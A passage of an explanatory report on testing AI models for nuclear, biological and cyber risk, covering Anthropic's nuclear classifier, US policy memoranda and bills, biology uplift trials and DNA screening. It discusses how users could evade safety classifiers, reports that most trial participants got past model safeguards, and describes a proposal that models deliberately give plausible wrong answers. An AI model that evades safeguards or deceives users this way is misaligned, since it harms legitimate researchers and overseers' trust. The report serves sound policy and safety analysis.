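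The company's evidence that the classifier catches real problems comes from its own staff. During routine tests, some of its red-teamers sent Claude deliberately concerning prompts without knowing that the classifier was running, and the classifier flagged them. These prompts were in one respect a better test than the artificial ones, because nobody had written them to test the classifier. But the red-teamers were imitating dangerous users, and someone hiding a real weapons programme would probably word their questions more carefully.

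The classifier's misses are much harder to measure, because Anthropic would have to read conversations the classifier had not flagged. If 1 in 100,000 conversations is concerning, a random sample of 100,000 would contain one on average, and the company would need to read millions to estimate a detection rate.

### Why most flags could be wrong

The same rarity affects what a flag means. Suppose Claude has 10 million conversations and 1 in 100,000 is concerning, for a total of 100. Suppose also that the classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. These numbers are invented, except for the 95%, which is close to Anthropic's result.

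The classifier catches 95 of the 100 concerning conversations. It also flags 1% of the 9,999,900 harmless ones, which is 99,999. That makes 100,094 flags, of which 95 are right, or about 1 in 1,050. In general:

share of flags that are right = (p × d) ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of conversations that are concerning, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. When p is very small, f dominates the result. In a test like Anthropic's, where about 73% of the prompts were concerning, more than 99% of the same classifier's flags would be right.

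The table shows how the result changes with the false-alarm rate. The last column gives the number of benign conversations a tester would have to run, with no false alarms, to be 95% confident that the classifier's false-alarm rate was no higher than the rate in that row.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms in 10 million conversations | Flags that are right | Benign test conversations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
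| 1% | 99,999 | 1 in 1,050 | about 300 |
| 0.1% | about 10,000 | 1 in 106 | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | about 1,000 | 1 in 12 | about 30,000 |
| 0.001% | about 100 | 1 in 2 | about 300,000 |

A test with about 80 benign prompts falls short of even the first row.

The classifier is still a reasonable way to choose which conversations to examine further. In the invented case, it narrows 10 million conversations to about 100,000 and keeps 95 of the 100 that matter. It would be a terrible way to decide which accounts to close or which users to report to the police. Reviewing every flagged conversation for one minute would take one person almost 1,700 hours.

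A second stage of review, like Anthropic's summarization system, reduces the number of flags to check. If it filtered out 99% of the false alarms and kept 95% of the true ones, about 1,000 false alarms and 90 true ones would remain, so about 1 in 12 of the remaining flags would be correct. The two stages together would miss about 10 of the 100 concerning conversations, compared with 5 for the classifier alone. If the classifier ran on only a tenth of the traffic, it would cover only about 10 of those 100 conversations.

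A person working on a weapon would probably have more than one conversation, which may make them easier to catch. If each conversation had an independent 5.2% chance of escaping the classifier, two would both escape only about 0.3% of the time. But the chances are unlikely to be independent, because someone whose wording escaped once would probably use similar wording again.

### Khlaaf's and Stephenson's objections

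Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, has a background in nuclear safety. She regards Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help anyone build a nuclear weapon as a magic trick and "security theater". According to the AI Now Institute's summary, she argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, there is nothing for the classifier to protect.

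Khlaaf's argument is a strong objection to treating a clean test as proof of good safeguards. A model that contains no secrets will never leak one, however weak its safeguards are. To learn anything about the safeguards, testers must first find out what the model can produce without them. NNSA may have done this, but it hasn't published the results.

The classifier may still be useful even if Claude has no access to secrets. John Aristotle Phillips, the Princeton student whom Zhang and Henderson cite, had no such access when he designed a bomb on paper in 1976, and a model might combine public physics in the same way. Training data scraped from the internet could also include leaked material that the developer has not noticed. And because the classifier looks for signs of weapons work, it could flag a user who was trying to build a bomb even if everything Claude told them was already public.

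Phillips's example also weakens the case for the classifier, though, because it suggests that Claude may give little extra help with the same task. How much harm the classifier prevents depends on who would use Claude and what they lack.

Oliver Stephenson, an AI policy specialist at the Federation of American Scientists, objects that Anthropic has not disclosed its risk model. A risk model would set out who might misuse Claude, at which stage of building a weapon, and how much difference the help would make. Without seeing it, outsiders can't judge whether the classifier's failure to flag 5.2% of concerning conversations is a serious weakness. An answer the classifier missed would matter little if the user had no nuclear material. A government with its own enrichment plant might gain more, but it could run an open-weight model on its own computers, where Anthropic's classifier has no effect.

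Anthropic and NNSA have a fair reason for some of this secrecy, because describing the most useful knowledge in detail would help the people they want to stop. But they could name the type of user and the general stage of a weapons programme without giving technical details. Researchers already discuss publicly how models might replace some of the skilled staff a state needs, and an official account at that level of detail would be a considerable improvement.

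There is also no published pass mark. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), which is mainly about military uses of AI, argues that evaluators have been lowering safety thresholds for general-purpose models in national security. It says AI should meet established risk thresholds, as other safety-critical systems must. By that standard, Anthropic and NNSA should have decided before the test what detection rate would be good enough, and explained why. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues more broadly that people should not accept high-stakes AI outputs purely on "institutional faith". Since nobody can publish all the evidence from tests involving nuclear secrets, a practical compromise is probably to let outsiders with security clearances check it.

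Anthropic offered its approach to other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and hoped they would build similar safeguards with NNSA. Such safeguards would help with closed models, but anyone running a downloaded open-weight model could leave the classifier out.

### The 2024 order to build nuclear tests

The Claude tests began as a voluntary project. Six months later, on 24 October 2024, President Biden made nuclear testing of AI models a standing government task through the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25. The memorandum put the AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor in the Commerce Department, in charge of unclassified safety tests on most subjects, including biological and chemical weapons. But it assigned nuclear risk to the Department of Energy, which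 would act mainly through NNSA, and gave the NSA a similar assignment for cyberattacks.

The department's main deadlines were these:

| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| 21 February 2025 | Seek to develop the ability to test models quickly for nuclear and radiological risks |
| 22 April 2025 | Complete initial evaluations of a frontier model within 30 days of NNSA getting access to it |
| 21 July 2025, then at least yearly | Report to the president on the findings, any corrective action needed and the quality of the test methods |

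Biden wanted NNSA to build facilities that could run tests using Restricted Data, automated evaluations that it would update regularly, and an interface for human red-teamers. NNSA also had to work out the technical and legal arrangements for moving models into these facilities quickly and securely, whether the models were government-owned, company-owned or open-weight. Open-weight models are the easiest to obtain because NNSA can download them without asking permission.

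The department had to test models largely unmodified and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning (further training) or other changes that might improve their performance. Comparing the results would answer part of Khlaaf's objection. If a fine-tuned copy still produced nothing dangerous, the original probably lacked the knowledge. A much better result from the copy would show that the original had an ability masked by its refusals or habits, which someone else might bring out.

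The yearly report was to include any steps needed to prevent unauthorised disclosure of Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act, so the government had at least recognised that a model might produce such data. But the memorandum did not specify what would happen to a company whose model produced it. Companies also did not have to take part, and the 30-day period began only once NNSA had the model.

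Every deadline fell after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. The partnership with Anthropic continued under him, as the classifier announcement in August shows. The reports were for the president, so the public had no direct way to know whether the department met the other deadlines.

### Limits on NNSA's AI spending

Congress then restricted NNSA's spending on AI to work that supports its own nuclear security missions. The restriction, in section 3117 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026, covers AI research, programmes, computing hardware and infrastructure, and also applies in later years. The text is in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, under the title *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 3117*.

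Testing whether a chatbot helps people build nuclear weapons almost certainly counts as a nuclear security mission, so section 3117 should not stop work like the Claude tests. But the section would make it harder for NNSA to become the government's general-purpose AI tester. Another agency could still have NNSA's laboratories examine a model for biological or cyber risks if it paid the full cost and the work did not interfere with the laboratories' nuclear duties. This exception covers only customers outside the Department of Energy. Congress also left the rest of the department and other agencies free to set up their own national security AI programmes.

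Section 3117 restricts spending but does not require any testing. The only order to test was still NSM-25, which a president could withdraw at any time.

### The break with Anthropic and the repeal of NSM-25

In February 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over military use of Claude. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Trump responded by telling most agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*.

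The dispute drew in NNSA, although it had nothing to do with the agency's tests. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reported on 6 March that, according to a spokesperson, the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of its technology. Testing Claude for weapons knowledge may not count as "using" it in the sense Trump meant. But an agency that must give up a company's products may find it awkward to keep testing them, and Anthropic had taken part voluntarily from the start.

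On 5 June 2026, Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI and national security. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds and replaces NSM-25 and its associated guidance. That ended the 2024 order to build nuclear tests for AI models, along with its deadlines and yearly report to the president.

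The public part of NSPM-11 contains no equivalent. It does include testing, but mostly of AI that the government wants to use. The NSA and the intelligence agencies had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing such systems. The Secretary of Energy was among the officials told to form partnerships with willing companies. These partnerships could include joint red-team exercises, but their purpose was to help protect American AI technology from theft and copying. A model could be reliable, secure and suited to military use and still explain weapons physics to the public.

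Government testing of AI models for nuclear weapons knowledge may not have stopped. NSPM-11 does not change agencies' existing legal powers, so NNSA can continue to test models if it has the money and a willing company. Trump also ordered a classified annex within 90 days (by early September), and it could include an assignment to test models for this knowledge. NSM-25 had a classified annex too, but Biden put the nuclear assignment in the public part, where companies and Congress could see it.

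Anthropic and the government were working together again by June 2026, this time on cybersecurity. The Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) describes tests in which one of the company's models looked for weaknesses in government computer networks. These tests show that the February order had not ended all cooperation, but they don't show whether nuclear testing continued. There has been no public statement about NNSA's partnership with Anthropic since the agency announced its review in March, and as of December 2026 it is unclear whether NNSA staff still test Claude.

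### The ATOMIC Act

A House bill, the *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment (ATOMIC) Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), would give NNSA a testing duty that a president could not cancel by memorandum. It would set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation Program at the Department of Energy. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, introduced the bill, H.R. 9965, on 27 July 2026 with Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat.

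The national laboratories would test whether models generate sensitive nuclear information, get past their own safeguards, deceive people or behave unpredictably in high-stakes settings. They would also help develop ways to contain such problems. The department would report to Congress within a year and then annually for the rest of the seven-year programme, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026). Under NSM-25, the report had gone to the president. Sending it to Congress would let more people outside the executive branch question the results, even if part of it were classified.

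Large developers would have to give the laboratories secure access and technical information. This is the biggest change from NSM-25, under which a company could decline. According to Jacobs's office, the bill covers companies that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over the previous five years. Deseret News, a Utah newspaper, reports that a company could also qualify by using a very large amount of computing power, and names OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and Meta as likely candidates. The newspaper gives the bill's threshold for an "advanced" model as 10^26 floating-point operations per second, but training is usually measured in total operations, and 10^26 makes more sense as a total.

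The bill defines an "AI nuclear incident" very broadly. The definition includes a model generating technical help with unlawfully building a nuclear weapon. It also includes loss of control over actual weapons, materials or facilities, a foreign adversary's interference with them, and scheming by an AI system in relation to weapons or stockpiles. Questioning a chatbot in a laboratory is a sensible way to look for the first kind of incident. It would reveal much less about the others, which depend on where someone has installed a model and what equipment it can operate.

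Generating Restricted Data would also count as an incident, apparently whether or not anyone could use it to do harm. Developers could not check for this themselves, so the provision would work only if NNSA told them what it had found. One way it might do so is through a list of shareable indicators, like the one it drew up for Anthropic.

Critics could say that the bill ignores smaller and foreign developers. When Deseret News raised this problem, Andrew Caprio, a legislative assistant to Maloy, said that many smaller companies train their models on the answers of large companies' models, so testing the large models would in effect test the rest. This is only partly convincing, because a model trained on another's answers may pick up some of its knowledge without its safeguards, and its developer may have added other training data. The laboratories would need to test such models separately,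 along with open-weight models that users have altered.

The sponsors present the bill as a research programme. Maloy wants the government to know what AI can do before deciding how to regulate it, and Caprio said that the tests were "not putting guardrails" on the technology. Deseret News reports that testing would come before public release, but neither the newspaper nor the sponsors say the department could block a model that did badly. The department's first report would recommend whether Congress should pass more laws.

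The official record lists only the introduced version of H.R. 9965. If the bill does not become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and its sponsors would have to introduce a new one.

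## Experiments on whether AI helps people toward biological weapons

NNSA keeps the results of its AI tests on nuclear weapons secret, but researchers have published many of their results on biological weapons. Since 2023, they have asked people to write attack plans, answer questions about laboratory work and do harmless laboratory work, some with AI and some without it. AI has helped people most with the questions and least with the laboratory work. However, the largest laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weaker evidence about the models people can use now.

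### Attack plans written with early models

RAND ran one of the first controlled studies, using models from summer 2023. It randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with either the internet alone or the internet and a language model, and experts rated how viable the plans were. The ratings did not differ significantly between the two groups. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) gives the p-value as 0.64, which means that a gap at least this large would appear about 64% of the time if the models made no difference.

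OpenAI published a larger study in January 2024, with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. All of them could use the internet, and half of each group could also use GPT-4. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the biologists with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than those without it, and the students 0.25 points higher. The uplift was not statistically significant, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes it as mild at most.

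These results were weak reassurance even at the time. With fifteen teams, RAND's study could detect only a large effect, and its participants used public models that sometimes refused to help. OpenAI avoided the second problem by using a version of GPT-4 with fewer restrictions. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest, because even if GPT-4 gave little help, a model three years newer might give more.

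### Questions about laboratory problems

In 2025, researchers from SecureBio (a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics), the Center for AI Safety and other institutions released the Virology Capabilities Test. It measures how well a person or model can troubleshoot complex laboratory procedures, according to the Center for AI Safety's *An Expert Virology Benchmark*. TIME reported that virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 37.6%.

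The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except AI and their colleagues. Their low scores partly reflect strict marking. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that, for each question, a person or model has to pick out every true statement from a list of 4 to 10. Random guessing would succeed once in 16 tries with four statements and once in 1,024 with ten.

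Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 and found that the top score on the VCT's text-only questions more than quadrupled over that period. But that score excludes questions that require images, which make up 172 of the 279 questions in the version of the test that the *Beam Model Technical Report* describes. It therefore doesn't measure how well models judge by eye, which is a large part of laboratory work.

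The VCT compares models with experts, but the usual worry is that a model could help a novice. Zhang and colleagues tested 57 novices on biology tasks that needed only a computer. Ten, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered written questions over two months, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. The other 47 could program, and each typically did one longer task in one of the two conditions. On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% with only the internet and 27.7% with AI, while experts without AI scored 22.2%.

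Across all eight sets of tasks, the researchers describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Accuracy itself rose roughly three and a half times, from about 5% to just over 17%. That is still a large gain, although it depends heavily on how ten people answered the written questions.

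AI made no measurable difference on one long task, where people scored 58.2% without it and 53.4% with it. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper at the start, and they suspect that participants therefore had to read the right literature but not search for it. If so, much of the help models give novices may come from finding the right source.

The models often did better alone than novices did with their help. On two benchmarks, the models alone scored 49.2% and 60.5%, while novices using them scored 25.3% and 42.2%. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

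Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. They conclude that current safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use. The figure may overstate the problem, because it would include anyone who met a refusal and did not mention it.

UK AISI tested something closer to practical work by asking non-experts to write instructions for a virology procedure. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that those using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible set (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* described this as "almost five times more likely", which again confuses odds with probability. If, say, 20% of people succeeded with the internet alone, 4.7 times the odds would raise that to 54%, less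 than three times as many.

### Planning trials with newer models

Anthropic ran its own planning trials before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants with only the internet scored an average of 25%, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%, each plus or minus 13 points. The company had judged that the risk would be acceptable with an uplift of up to 2.8 times. The measured uplift was about 2.5 times, but with such small groups the true figure could easily have been above 2.8.

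Dividing the AI-assisted group's score by the control group's is also an awkward way to measure uplift. If the control group scores 25%, the ratio can't exceed four, however good the model is. If the control group happens to include a few able people, the ratio falls even though the model hasn't changed.

Anthropic later tested PhD-level biologists in a trial reported in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. They scored 0.64 out of 1 with a model and 0.37 with the internet alone, a statistically significant difference. None of their plans was fully viable.

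Amazon and Nemesys Insights, a consultancy, ran a much larger planning trial. Gupta and colleagues report that it had 527 participants across the four CBRN categories, including 139 who worked on biology. The biology participants had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the subject. Some had only an internet search engine, and some had an unreleased frontier model from the start. Others wrote a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. The experts who scored the plans did not know which ones involved AI.

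The researchers counted uplift as "material" only if the model improved both new plans and revised plans on the same measure. Each improvement had to be statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scale. Biological weapons did not meet this standard on any measure and showed the least uplift of the four categories. Only radiological weapons met it, and Amazon added safeguards in that category before releasing the model.

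This is better evidence than RAND's 15 teams could provide, but "no material uplift" does not mean no uplift. A model that greatly improved new plans but did nothing for revised ones would fail the test for material uplift. Gupta and colleagues did not name the model, so readers cannot tell how it compares with those in other trials. As in all planning studies, the experts had to guess how well a plan would work, because nobody could ethically try it.

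### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people for a laboratory trial, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Between June and August 2025, they attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked alone on five harmless tasks that together resembled much of the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

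The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers turned off. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being assigned to a group. Staff provided a stocked laboratory, safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions. The assessors did not know who had used AI.

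The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters, multiplying it by about 2.6, or having any effect in between.

The interval is wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would require roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as took part.

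The other measures were more favourable to AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was statistically significant (79.7% compared with 62.5%). The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. The researchers tracked 22 stages across four of the tasks, and for 21 of those stages, the share of people who reached the stage was higher in the AI group.

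Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI would multiply success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial because completion rates were low, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had registered in advance. The models probably gave modest help. A somewhat larger benefit is possible, but a very large one is unlikely for these models and these users.

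The trial's participants also did not have to buy supplies, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, as a real attacker might have to. A model could help with some of that too, so leaving it out could make the measured uplift either too high or too low.

Transformer quotes AISI's report as saying that internal studies found "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks when given access to an LLM". This may well be true, but establishing uplift also requires the success rate of novices who had no model. More than half of Active Site's internet group learned to grow cells, a task the researchers had expected to be hard for beginners.

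### Why high scores did not carry over to the bench

An expert who writes a test question makes the model's task easier by using the right terms and including only the relevant details. A beginner may not know which details are relevant, which follow-up question to ask or when an answer is wrong. Hong and colleagues found that 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. People who used AI more did not do better at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to see the models as less useful, while the group without AI increasingly believed that it would have helped.

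The models were also wrong quite often. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) used the trial's chat transcripts and lab notebooks to re-examine one task that began with a design decision at a computer, where a language model should have been most useful. Sixty people in the AI group got as far as requesting materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as requesting the right ones. But many had requested several options and then used the wrong one. Only 29 used a workable design in their last attempt, and 12 of those succeeded.

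In the original count, 12 of 56 people (21%) managed the manual part of the task, compared with 12 of 29 (41%) in the new count. Bad advice therefore explains some of the failures that might otherwise be put down to poor manual skill. The second percentage could be too high, because people who noticed a model's mistakes may also have been better at lab work, and Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the others might have failed anyway.

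This affects whether the trial's results still apply. If the novices had failed only for lack of manual skill, a better model might have made little difference. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. They expect future trials to find more uplift, but they base this prediction about people on tests of models, and the earlier gap between test scores and bench results is a reason for caution. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as a worst case for later models.

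### The argument from tacit skill

People who doubt that AI will produce many new bioweapon makers usually point to tacit knowledge. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes, argued in her 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons* that even well-funded programmes struggled because the necessary skill belonged to experienced teams and did not transfer easily through documents. A language model's output is much like a document, so by this argument AI removes only a lesser obstacle.

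Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that the term covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate how long a beginner would need for each:

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a written procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
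| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills. They note that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022, and that thousands of students, some still at school, enter an international bioengineering competition every year. The basic skills are therefore common, but most of these people had teachers. The estimates in the table also come from the scientists' own experience, not from a trial.

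Models can now do some of what a teacher does, such as writing a plan for someone's level of knowledge, answering questions as the work proceeds and examining the results. AISI found that the best models in 2025 were up to 90% better than human experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 routine tasks in reading raw laboratory data, such as ambiguous images and conflicting observations. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and lists areas in which models still fall short. These tasks are closer to bench work than written questions are, though somebody still has to produce the data.

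Active Site's trial supports part of each argument. Growing cells requires sterile technique and judging cells by eye, the kind of skill that people supposedly learn only from a mentor, but most beginners managed it without one. This supports Jia and colleagues' argument. However, about 94% of participants failed to complete the three central tasks in eight weeks, even with a stocked laboratory and no need for secrecy. Skill was evidently still an obstacle for most of them, whether they lacked manual ability or good advice.

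How much AI helps depends on which of these skills a dangerous project requires. If routine skills are enough, the barrier falls as models get better at teaching them, and some people could overcome it without AI. If a project needs someone who can diagnose a failure that nobody has seen before, the barrier would last until models could do that from a beginner's description. The skills required probably vary between projects, and researchers have good reason not to publish the details.

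Most of the trials also tested novices. A trained biologist already has the manual skills, can tell when a model is wrong and may need help with only one unfamiliar step. The planning scores from Anthropic's trial with PhD-level biologists suggest that such people benefit from AI help. But there are far fewer of them than novices, so whether they add more to the total risk depends on how many would ever make an attempt.

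### How Anthropic and OpenAI acted without proof

Companies had to make decisions before most of this evidence existed. On 22 May 2025, about a month before Active Site's trial began, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), protections it had never used before. Its policy requires them for a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use CBRN weapons. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out this ability, as it had for earlier models, though it had not established that Claude Opus 4 had it. It called the step precautionary and provisional. Zhang and colleagues name the planning trials as one of the reasons for it.

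Under ASL-3, classifiers monitor conversations in real time and block a narrow range of CBRN help, and stricter security makes the model's weights harder to steal. The security supports the blocking, because a thief with the weights could run the model without the classifiers.

OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks. The company treated it as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, again as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. Under OpenAI's policy, a model is "High" if it meaningfully helps people with basic training create known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. The fixed date is sensible because small increases in capability could otherwise add up unnoticed.

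Neither policy includes a number that an outsider could check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". The scores measure what companies wrote, and a company may behave better or worse than its policy. But a vague threshold makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its promise.

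A simple comparison shows when it is reasonable to act without proof. Let p be the chance that a model gives serious help, H the expected harm that safeguards would then prevent, and C the cost of the safeguards to everyone else. Safeguards are worth having if:

p × H > C

If H is 100 times C, any chance above 1% is enough to justify acting. A company that waits until it is fairly sure is behaving as though H were not much larger than C, which is hard to defend when the harm might be a pandemic.

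Nobody knows H, and a large enough guess at it can justify any restriction. Judge Warren's reasoning in the *Progressive* case had the same weakness. This weakness matters less for measures that impose little burden and are easy to reverse. Anthropic, for example, kept the option of removing ASL-3 protections from Claude Opus 4 if later evidence showed they were unnecessary.

Companies may find such a decision hard to reverse. Even a trial with 153 people could not rule out a doubling of the success rate, and by the time a larger trial was finished, newer models would have replaced the ones tested. A rule that applies safeguards whenever a company cannot rule out serious help will therefore tend to apply them to every frontier model from now on. That may be the right policy, but it differs from responding to evidence about a particular model.

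### What the safeguards cost biologists

Much of the knowledge that could help someone make a pathogen also helps people develop vaccines and treatments. A classifier that blocks questions about dangerous viruses will sometimes block the scientists who study those viruses and have the most reason to ask. Narrow classifiers block fewer of these scientists but still block some, and a blocked researcher may switch to an open-weight model that has no classifier. AISI estimated in December 2025 that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones.

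Companies have tried to reduce the burden of restrictions by loosening them for known users. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026), the company's specialised life-sciences model became available worldwide in September 2026 to eligible organisations in a trusted-access programme. This arrangement is reasonable for a drug company or a large university, but less useful to an independent researcher or a small laboratory that can't qualify. It also lets a private company decide which biologists get the best tools.

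Vetting also can't establish what a qualified person intends to do. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, discusses five cases Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 in which scientists used Claude for biology research that worried the company. Anthropic blocked the conversations, though Gounder notes that no law required it to. A trusted-access programme is most likely to admit scientists, so a company still needs to monitor what they do after admitting them.

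Zhang and colleagues suggest giving plausible but wrong answers instead of refusing. They argue that a determined person who is refused will know to look elsewhere, whereas a wrong answer may waste that person's time. This could work against a novice, who is unlikely to notice the error. But it would be bad for a legitimate biologist whom a classifier had flagged by mistake, because false laboratory advice can ruin months of work or injure someone. It would also give every user a reason to distrust correct answers about biology.

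### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists routinely order custom DNA from companies that make it. These companies can screen orders, a control that doesn't depend on what an AI model knows or how well its safeguards work. They compare the requested sequence with a database of sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins, and they check who the customer is. If something looks worrying, a specialist can ask what the order is for before the company decides whether to fill it.

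Screening orders works the same way whether the customer got the idea from a closed model, an open-weight model or a textbook. It also affects fewer legitimate researchers than restricting chatbots, because most orders don't involve dangerous organisms and people can still ask chatbots whatever they like.

The possible benefit of screening DNA orders is large compared with the uplift in the trials. In the invented case of a model that raises the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3%, if every attempt involved a DNA order and screening stopped 90% of attempts, the success rate would fall to 0.03%, less than a third of the rate before the model existed. Real screening might stop a smaller share, but it can offset a good deal of uplift even if no one has measured that uplift.

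The law on screening is incomplete. In the United States, a 2024 White House framework required researchers, as a condition of federal funding, to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen, starting in spring 2025. It did not cover other buyers. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Gounder was still writing about gaps in DNA screening and in federal rules for risky research in September 2026.

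A Senate bill from early 2026, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, would have the Commerce Department require screening by companies that sell synthetic DNA. The European Commission proposed mandatory screening for the European Union in December 2025, as part of its Biotech Act. Britain has relied on voluntary guidance since 2024.

Companies that screen orders have a commercial reason to want a law requiring it. Checking orders costs money, and following up a suspicious one can delay or lose a sale. Under a voluntary system, careless competitors avoid these costs. A legal requirement would remove that advantage, provided a regulator tested whether the screening worked.

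## AI models that can break into computer networks

Cyberattack is the first of the three areas in which a model has clearly crossed a dangerous threshold, and the public evidence is much stronger than for nuclear or biological weapons. In April 2026, models took over a small, weakly defended practice network in some attempts. By December, they took over a well-secured one in every attempt. OpenAI also said that one of its models had reached the company's highest danger level, and was not just being classified that way as a precaution.

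### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in a few weeks the model had found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human steering, and often worked out how to exploit them. Some of the flaws had survived decades of human review and millions of automated tests.

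Outsiders could check only a few of these claims at first, because describing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. Anthropic described three flaws that the software's maintainers had already fixed. For many others, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from a document but doesn't reveal its contents. Once Anthropic releases the details, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had them in April, though a match doesn't show how serious each flaw is.

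Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The company expected similar abilities to spread soon, perhaps to less careful developers, so it wanted the people responsible for the software to find and fix its flaws first. It also needed time to develop safeguards, which it planned to test on a less capable model.

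### Question sets, ranges and defended networks

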